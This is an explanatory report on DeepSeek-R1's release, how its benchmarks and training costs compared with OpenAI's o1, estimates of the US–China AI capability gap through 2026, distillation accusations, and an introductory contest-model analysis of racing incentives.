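# DeepSeek-R1, the US–China AI gap and the responses of investors, companies and governments

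## What DeepSeek released and how it came to be seen as a narrowing gap

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, affiliated with a hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored about as well on published tests as o1, which the American company OpenAI had released over the preceding months. Anyone could download R1 for free. Within a week it was a leading news story in the United States, and many investors, executives and officials had concluded that the American lead in AI was smaller than they had thought.

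Their conclusion was about the *perceived gap*, which is how far people believe one country's best model trails another's. The *capability gap* is how far it actually trails, measured in points on a common scale or in months of delay. The two do not necessarily change together. In January 2025 the perceived gap shrank in a few days, far faster than any model improves.

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and what it writes depends on its *parameters*, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. An ordinary chat model starts its answer at once, while a *reasoning model* has had extra training to write out long working, in which it tries approaches and checks steps, before answering. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters, also called weights, for others to run and modify. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "fully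 open-source", but Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) pointed out in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that the company had not released its training data, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI (2024) introduced its reasoning models on 12 September 2024 with an early version called o1-preview. The reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for the company's existing model, GPT-4o. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning steps from users, which the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the same day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024).

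DeepSeek previewed a comparable model, R1, within about two months, in November 2024 according to Verdict. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that it matched o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. In mid-December OpenAI opened the full o1 to outside developers, at first only to those spending at least $1,000 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available* (2024). Later that month DeepSeek published V3, an ordinary chat model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token, which saves a great deal of computation. R1 is the V3 base model with further training, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, judged that building such a good base model had been most of the difficulty.

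The further training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked each answer against the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and gave a reward. The training method then weighted each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the parameters shift accordingly. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its answers grew longer over the run, it began writing "wait" and rechecking its work, and its accuracy on the AIME, an American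 school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its working and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model with added rounds of training on curated examples.

The table gives R1's scores beside those of the December version of o1, on every test for which DeepSeek listed both.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
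|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
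| MMLU | general academic knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| DROP | reading comprehension | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 won five tests each, though Epoch AI counted six to five for o1 because DeepSeek lists Codeforces twice, as a rating and as a percentile. R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, and well behind on obscure facts and code editing. The comparison may slightly favour R1, because DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's own reports, since o1 was hard to access from mainland China, and because laboratories tend to publish the tests on which they do well. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still the better model, by a small margin. Users also rated the two models similarly. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous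 answers and pick one.

R1 had not caught up with all of OpenAI's models. The Decoder noted at the launch that OpenAI had already introduced o3, a successor to o1. But o3 was not yet on sale, so R1 was close to the *frontier* in the sense of the best publicly available models. Another Chinese model was also close to that frontier. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day and reported a score of 77.5% on the AIME.

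R1 was much cheaper for developers to use than o1. According to VentureBeat, o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, about 27 times R1's prices of $0.55 and $2.19.

### What the cost figures cover

Epoch AI attributed most of the 27-fold price difference to OpenAI's profit margin, with DeepSeek charging close to what the service cost to run, and did not think R1 was fundamentally more efficient to operate. The claim that startled people most was about the cost of training, for which the well-known figure is about $5.6 million.

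The $5.6 million figure is for training V3 and comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which predates R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have slower links between chips than Nvidia's H100. This took 2.788 million chip-hours, nearly all for the initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The company assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Immediately after that figure, the engineers wrote that it left out "prior research and ablation experiments", the trial runs that showed them what worked. It also leaves out salaries. Two weeks after R1's release, Mercer and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute repeated the $5.6 million figure as a fiftieth of what comparable models cost, without mentioning what it left out.

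DeepSeek did not give a training cost for R1 until the revised paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It reported 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour. This included $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for preparing training examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. Adding V3's training run brings the total to about $5.9 million. Epoch AI had earlier estimated around $1 million for the reasoning stage, but warned that it had to guess how many answers DeepSeek generated at each step.

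Outsiders could check these numbers with arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI calculated that 2,048 such chips, running for the 55 days DeepSeek reported, would have done this at about 23% of their maximum speed, which is unimpressive. Epoch AI saw no evidence of under-reporting and wrote that the stated cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

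The doubts that persisted were mostly about how many chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, founder of the American data company Scale AI, said he believed it had 50,000 H100s. Mercer and colleagues relay this without supporting evidence. Even if it were true, it would not contradict the V3 report, because a company can own many chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. But 50,000 chips would cost about $876 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. A newcomer hoping to repeat R1 from scratch would need to know about DeepSeek's total computing resources as well as the cost of the final training run, which was under $6 million.

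Like-for-like comparisons still favour DeepSeek. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites Stanford University's estimates of computing costs for other models: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's lower cost is partly due to timing, since GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and training methods improve every year, and partly due to its own engineering. Epoch AI noted that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 used about twice as much computation as V3 and performed considerably worse.

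OpenAI raised another objection on 29 January, suggesting that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". *Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. If DeepSeek had done this on a significant scale, OpenAI would have borne part of the cost of developing R1. DeepSeek's researchers addressed this in the revised paper. They wrote that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but that they had not added such material on purpose.

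### What Americans had believed about their lead

How surprising R1 was depended on what one had thought beforehand, and opinions had differed widely.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, told a defence forum, "We're a couple of years ahead of China." Breaking Defense (2023) reported the remark in the context of AI and supercomputing. In the fuller quotation in The Washington Times (2023), it directly follows a sentence about semiconductor design, so it may have been an estimate for chips. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, was clearly talking about AI when he told Bloomberg that the United States led by "two or three years probably", which in his world was "an eternity" (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). Analytics India Magazine had reported the claim by 20 May 2024, in *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. That week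 Chandler and Gordon (2024), in *The one key difference between the U.S. and China*, called the United States the "clear AI front-runner" and described Chinese start-ups as behind in both technology and fundraising.

Schmidt changed his mind about the gap before R1 existed. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reports that he told a Harvard forum in November 2024 that the United States was falling behind China. A year earlier, at the same venue, he had said the opposite. In another Bloomberg interview (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*), he admitted he had been wrong to put China two to two and a half years behind. He gave two Chinese models as the reason, Alibaba's Qwen and one that the transcript spells "Hongyong", and did not mention DeepSeek.

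Estimates from inside the industry were shorter. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI later recalled that the company had told senior US officials it was four to six months ahead of its competition, according to The Washington Times (2025). Release dates fit that fairly well. R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview and about five weeks after developers got the full o1, though these intervals somewhat understate OpenAI's lead because it already had o3. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, had estimated the gap at six to nine months. In an interview that The Kathmandu Post (2025) published in March, he cut this to perhaps three months in some core technologies and said China was ahead in certain areas.

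So OpenAI's estimate needed little revision, but Schmidt's of May 2024 needed a great deal. Longer estimates seem to have been common outside the laboratories. GZERO Media's *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions* recalled that America's advantage in chips had made its lead "seem insurmountable". *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025) reported that by March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considered it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two. That was still longer than the lead OpenAI had been describing to officials.

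### The week between the release and the reaction

R1's scores and prices were public on 20 January, and V3's training cost had been public since December, but most people didn't react until 27 January or just after.

On 25 January researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that they had applied a similar method to a much smaller model, using only 8,000 mathematics problems, and had raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. The method evidently worked for researchers outside DeepSeek. An essay in The Spectator Australia, written within days of the Hong Kong result, argued that the US and China were "converging on a tie" and that technical leads would now last months or weeks.

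Meanwhile, the public was trying R1 through DeepSeek's free app, which displayed the model's reasoning. OpenAI had launched o1-preview to paying subscribers, with a limit of 30 messages a week, and did not show them its reasoning. R1 was probably the first reasoning model many people had used, so some of their astonishment may have been at reasoning models in general. By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. Technology shares fell steeply the same day, which drew coverage from the general press. The fall resulted from a change in opinion, and the headlines about it changed opinion further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* noted that many people were soon calling the episode a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

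In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) tracked how the news spread by counting posts containing "deepseek" from 1 January to 1 March 2025. They studied 17 groups of Bluesky users, six with some connection to AI and eleven from academic disciplines. The groups closest to the technology (AI researchers, general AI enthusiasts, computer scientists and engineers) showed a small rise in posts just after 20 January, while the others stayed almost flat until the 27th. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data for a reliable estimate, posting peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after 27 January.

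The researchers also asked whether people took up the subject from accounts they followed or from outside. To isolate outside influence, they took users who followed nobody discussing DeepSeek at the time, and compared the rate at which those users began posting about it on 27 January with the rate in a quiet period. The rate rose 19-fold among AI researchers, 342-fold among economists and 505-fold among sociologists and anthropologists. The contrast is partly because AI researchers were already discussing DeepSeek in quiet weeks. Members of a group could also have been passing the news to one another, which Huynh and colleagues estimated separately, on a scale where a value above 1 means that discussion can grow through the group's own follow network. At their peak, the sociologists and anthropologists reached 1.40, close to the computer scientists' 1.46, while the economists reached only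 1.03. Participation was still highest near the field, at 10.7% among the AI researchers, compared with 5.1% among the economists and 2.7% among the sociologists.

These are prominent accounts on a single platform, and Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as the event date because of the press coverage, so the sizes of the jumps are less reliable than the two-stage pattern. Keyword counts also do not measure how people interpreted the news.

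### Closeness news and cost news

R1 brought the news that a Chinese company had come close to the best American models (*closeness news*) and that a strong model had become much cheaper to make and run, wherever it was made (*cost news*). Commentary at the time mixed the two. The *Spectator Australia* essay predicted a tie and, a few lines later, observed that language models "just got a lot cheaper" and that the need for vast arrays of special chips had diminished.

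A model's closeness to the frontier and its cost are logically independent, and a later release separated them. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on a widely used composite index. Moonshot charged $3 and $15 per million tokens, and running the whole index on K3 cost only 29% less than running it on OpenAI's best model. K3 was near the frontier at roughly frontier prices, so its release was news about closeness but very little about cost. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, used this difference to compare the R1 and K3 episodes, and concluded that investors in January 2025 had responded mainly to R1's cheapness.

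There was also better evidence for R1's performance than for its training cost. Anyone with enough hardware could download the model and test it, but the cost figure came from DeepSeek, and outsiders could check only whether it was plausible.

For the study of races, the distinction affects what one should expect to happen next. When the two sides learn that they are close, each has reason to think the other has a better chance of leading next. News of lower costs gives both reason to think that a given amount of computing produces more capability than they thought, which might lead a company to buy fewer chips or to buy more and aim higher. Lower costs could also narrow the gap in future, because an American advantage in chips counts for less if good models need fewer of them. But this is not certain, since DeepSeek had published its methods and American companies could use them too, with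 more chips.

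## How far behind Chinese models were, and are

R1's launch scores showed it roughly level with o1 on ten tests, but they did not measure how far behind Chinese models were. Measuring that requires combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one ability score per model, then finding when the other side first reached that score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index also estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply results on it rise with ability, so a model can get a score without taking every test. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

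### From a score to a lag in months

Epoch AI converts scores into a lag in months. It takes the best Chinese model available on a given day, finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, and counts the time since then. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3. OpenAI had released its first two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and they scored 135.3 and 136.4. The full o1, released that December, scored 142.3. The best American score therefore rose from three points below R1's to three points above it, and no American company released a model at R1's level.

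R1 was 130 days, or 4.3 months, behind counting from the release of o1-mini, the last leading American model that it beat, and 34 days behind counting from 17 December, when developers got access to o1. Read literally, Epoch AI's rule implies the shorter figure, because o1-mini was still the best American model until o1 arrived. But the shortest lag that Epoch AI reports for any date since 2023 is four months, so it apparently counts from o1-mini's release. One compromise is to draw a straight line between the two models' scores. The line reaches R1's score of 139.3 at the end of October 2024, which puts R1 about 2.7 months behind. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's margins of error for R1 (136.9 to 141.2) and o1 (140.0 to 143.9) overlap.

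Epoch AI found that Chinese models were 4 to 14 months behind US models, with a mean of 7 months, from 2023 to mid-December 2025, when its data end. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The 4-month lag fits the timing of R1's release. The lag then grew again, because OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and no Chinese model had passed it by the end of the data.

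Epoch AI has since updated its scores, and the figures it used on 1 September 2026 allow the same calculation for later models. The table gives both ways of counting.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Months since the last US leader it beat | Months since the first US leader that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 4.3 (o1-mini) | 1.1 (o1) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 7.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6.7 (o3) |
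| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | 6.4 (GPT-5 Pro) | 5.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 149.2 | 10.4 (o3-pro) | 8.5 (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

None of the later models came as close to US models as R1 by either count, though Kimi K3 was only a month further behind than R1 by the longer count. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was five to six months behind, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released four days later, was at least eight and a half months behind.

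The same gap in points also represents a shorter lag than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores rose by 6 points a year among ordinary chat models and have risen by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. A three-point gap equalled six months of progress at the older pace and equals about two and a half now.

### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

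CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 200 points of additional ability triple the odds of success. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds by about 13, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 would solve half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI plots each country's leading models against their release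 dates and fits a trend line for each country. V4's score was similar to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek gave a shorter estimate. In its technical paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the company concedes a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". The paper's benchmark scores, taken at face value, suggest an even shorter lag. CAISI thought they would make V4 about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

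CAISI's own results show where the disagreement comes from.

| Test | What it covers | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | expert-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
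| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

On the six tests from SWE-bench Verified down, V4 averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. Anyone who used only those tests would conclude that DeepSeek was under three months behind. On hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's paper included, V4 averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. These three tests carry half the total weight in CAISI's evaluation, because CAISI weights five subject areas equally and hacking and abstract reasoning contain only one test each.

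CAISI's selection of tests is easier to trust than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it kept the PortBench questions private, so no developer could have trained on them. It also reproduced the GPQA score DeepSeek reported, which makes a faulty installation of V4 unlikely.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap where CAISI's chart shows a widening one, and warned that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That suspicion has some basis. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the centre's first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI's method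 also has weaknesses. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and its formula allows tasks to differ in difficulty but treats them all as equally good indicators of one general ability.

Still, Epoch AI, which does not answer to politicians, also places V4 just below GPT-5, using a different formula and different tests. A lag of eight months therefore seems about right for V4. The estimate is less certain for China as a whole, because Kimi K2.6 scored higher than V4 on Epoch AI's index.

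CAISI also tested the original R1, and its results qualify the impression of parity in January 2025. CAISI published the scores in December 2025 with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. R1 got 72.6% on GPQA, in line with the 71.5% DeepSeek had reported for the Diamond version, but only 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half of DeepSeek's 49.2%. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to run low, probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets, but GPT-5 still reached 63.0% in the same table. The table doesn't include o1, so it can't be used to estimate R1's lag, but the scores suggest that R1 was closer to the frontier at answering questions than at long practical tasks.

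In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, so by then DeepSeek had lost its price advantage, at least on CAISI's tests. DeepSeek regained some of it in 2026 with V4, which was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

### Open models and Chinese models

Much of the evidence on the gap compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer's service. Independent researchers made this comparison on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open-weight models took to cross each threshold after a closed model first did. For example, R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, and each counts as one measurement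 for January 2025.

In about 110 such measurements, the gap was smallest around R1's release and grew afterwards. By spring 2026 it was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, most likely because developers of open-weight models have trained more heavily on material resembling the public tests. The private gap may also look too large because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the developer, and some hosts run the models badly. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so the researchers had to judge, with an AI model's help, which steps to count.

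Epoch AI, using a different method, also found that the gap had widened. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four between January and May 2026. The four-month figure is a low estimate because it counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. Open-weight models scored 8 points lower on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

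The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between Chinese and American models. Meta, OpenAI and France's Mistral have released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best Qwen models closed. The two gaps have been nearly the same since mid-2024 only because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and the leading American ones do not. Before then, the best open-weight models were often American, and when the researchers reran the 17-benchmark analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the early gap was considerably larger. The two gaps could diverge again if Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, because the open-weight lag would grow while China's stayed the same.

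### Conflicting estimates in 2026

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between the US and China "has effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), the Stanford report said R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025 and the two countries have traded the lead several times since. In March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at 10% to 15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. By 9 October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

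Small percentages like these can correspond to lags of several months. Kimi K3 scored 3.2% below the leading American model, Claude Fable 5, on Epoch AI's index, but was four to five months behind in time. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, K3's deficit would become 8%, although the models would be the same. A falling percentage on a consistent measure is some evidence that a gap is narrowing, but a figure of 3% or 6% alone does not show how large the gap is.

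Estimates of K3's lag also vary with the index. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind those two models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from that index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months from Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short programming problems, both of which K3 does well, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. K3 is much weaker at the research-level mathematics in FrontierMath, which is one of the tests in Epoch AI's index. It scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on that test.

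K3 is also weaker than the strongest American models at hacking, according to tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, published in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

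ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 had dropped from third place to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC that the gap was "narrow and fragile". When many models score almost the same, a small American improvement moves several of them past a Chinese one, so a drop of six places in two months does not mean that K3 got worse or that China fell far behind. The next Chinese release can reverse the change. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported such a reversal in October, when Moonshot's K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index.

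A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that open-weight models' lag at hacking was broadly unchanged since July, when the institute estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. The institute's figures apply only to hacking, but NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reported the July estimate as if it covered AI in general.

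Some of the figures conflict because they refer to different things. Ahmed's nine months is a warning about what may happen, and K3.1 Pro ranks high on an index that favours agent work and coding. Measurements with published methods mostly put the best Chinese model of the moment four to six months behind, with shorter lags on coding and agent work and longer ones on some private tests. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. On Epoch AI's index, it narrowed between K2 Thinking and K3, but it was narrower still in January 2025.

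### What the scores leave out

All of these lags measure how long ago American companies reached the level Chinese companies have now, not how long Chinese companies will need to reach the present American level. R1 was one to four months behind by the first measure, but Chinese companies then took about a year to outscore o3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had announced o3 but was not yet selling it when DeepSeek released R1. The first Chinese model to outscore it was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen after its announcement, though Kimi K2 Thinking had come within a point in November. OpenAI may have improved o3 between its announcement and its release in April, in which case thirteen months is somewhat too long.

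Unreleased models make the gap much harder to measure. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public results exist, and companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it for selected organisations. Counting Mythos does not change how long K3 took to reach a level American models had already reached, because American companies had passed that level with models they sold openly. But it does lengthen the time Chinese models would need to match the best American model. scaling01 extended the trend lines and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos around March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. Projections like this assume steady progress, however, and K3 was well above the Chinese trend.

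Scores also don't measure how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with more computing power can run more experiments, serve more customers and use more copies of its best model for AI research. Two companies with equal scores today may therefore have very different chances of producing the next leading model. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, whose GLM models are among China's best, has said that the gap may be widening.

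### Distillation and independent ability

If Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, their scores would partly reflect American work. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it suspected DeepSeek of this, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Both accusers compete with these companies and have an interest in the claim being believed. DeepSeek denies deliberately using OpenAI's outputs.

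Distillation can work. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI calculates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. It guesses, on thin evidence, that distillation could cut the computing needed for a given level of ability several-fold, which would greatly reduce a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it.

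The accusation that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs only partly applies to R1, because DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's hidden reasoning, and R1-Zero learned from automatic checks on its own answers. OpenAI's outputs may have improved the V3 base model, but nobody outside the two companies knows by how much.

The doubt is more serious for the models of 2026. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers had improved faster than the American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since roughly August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation would explain that, but so would heavy training on tasks like those in the index, or the usual advantage of pursuing approaches that others have already shown to work. Distillation could also explain the larger gaps on private tests, since distilled models can do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use,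 but training on test-like material would produce the same pattern.

The source of a model's ability doesn't matter to someone choosing which model to use, but it greatly affects the developer's chance of taking the lead, because a developer cannot distil from a model that nobody has built yet. American efforts to block distillation may eventually show how much Chinese developers relied on it. If those efforts succeed and the Chinese lag then grows, the earlier scores probably depended a good deal on American models. Ahmed's article lists the crackdown as one reason the lag might reach nine months, but it also lists export controls and the state of China's own chips, which would slow Chinese developers even if they had never distilled anything.

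## What contest models predict when rivals draw close

A narrower gap could lead the leader to speed up or slow down. It may speed up if it had felt safely ahead, or slow down if it had been spending heavily to keep its rival far behind and now sees less point in doing so. Economists compare these effects using *contest models*, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize. *Patent race models* are contest models that unfold over time, so each side may see the other's progress and adjust. In AI, the resources, or *effort*, are mainly computing power, researchers and money. The prize is whatever comes from having the best models, mostly profit for a company and economic or military advantage for a government.

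### The lottery contest

The simplest contest works like a lottery in which each side buys tickets. Economists call it a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Two players choose their efforts, x₁ and x₂, at the same time, and player 1 wins with probability

p = a·x₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂).

The number *a* is the advantage of player 1 (the leader) over player 2 (the follower). If *a* is 2, a dollar from the leader buys as many tickets as two dollars from the follower. The prize is worth V to either player, and each unit of effort costs 1.

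Each player adds effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly 1. For the leader this means V·a·x₂ / (a·x₁ + x₂)² = 1, and for the follower V·a·x₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂)² = 1. The two conditions can hold together only if x₁ = x₂, and substituting that back gives

x₁ = x₂ = aV / (1 + a)².

So both sides spend the same amount, however unequal they are, and the advantage affects only who is likely to win. With a prize of 100:

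| Leader's advantage *a* | Leader's chance of winning | Spending by each side | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 2 | 67% | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 1.25 | 56% | 24.7 | 30.9 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The drop in spending at high values of *a* is called the *discouragement effect*, which *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) illustrates with this same contest. The follower holds back because more effort would hardly improve its poor chance of winning, and the leader does so because it will probably win anyway.

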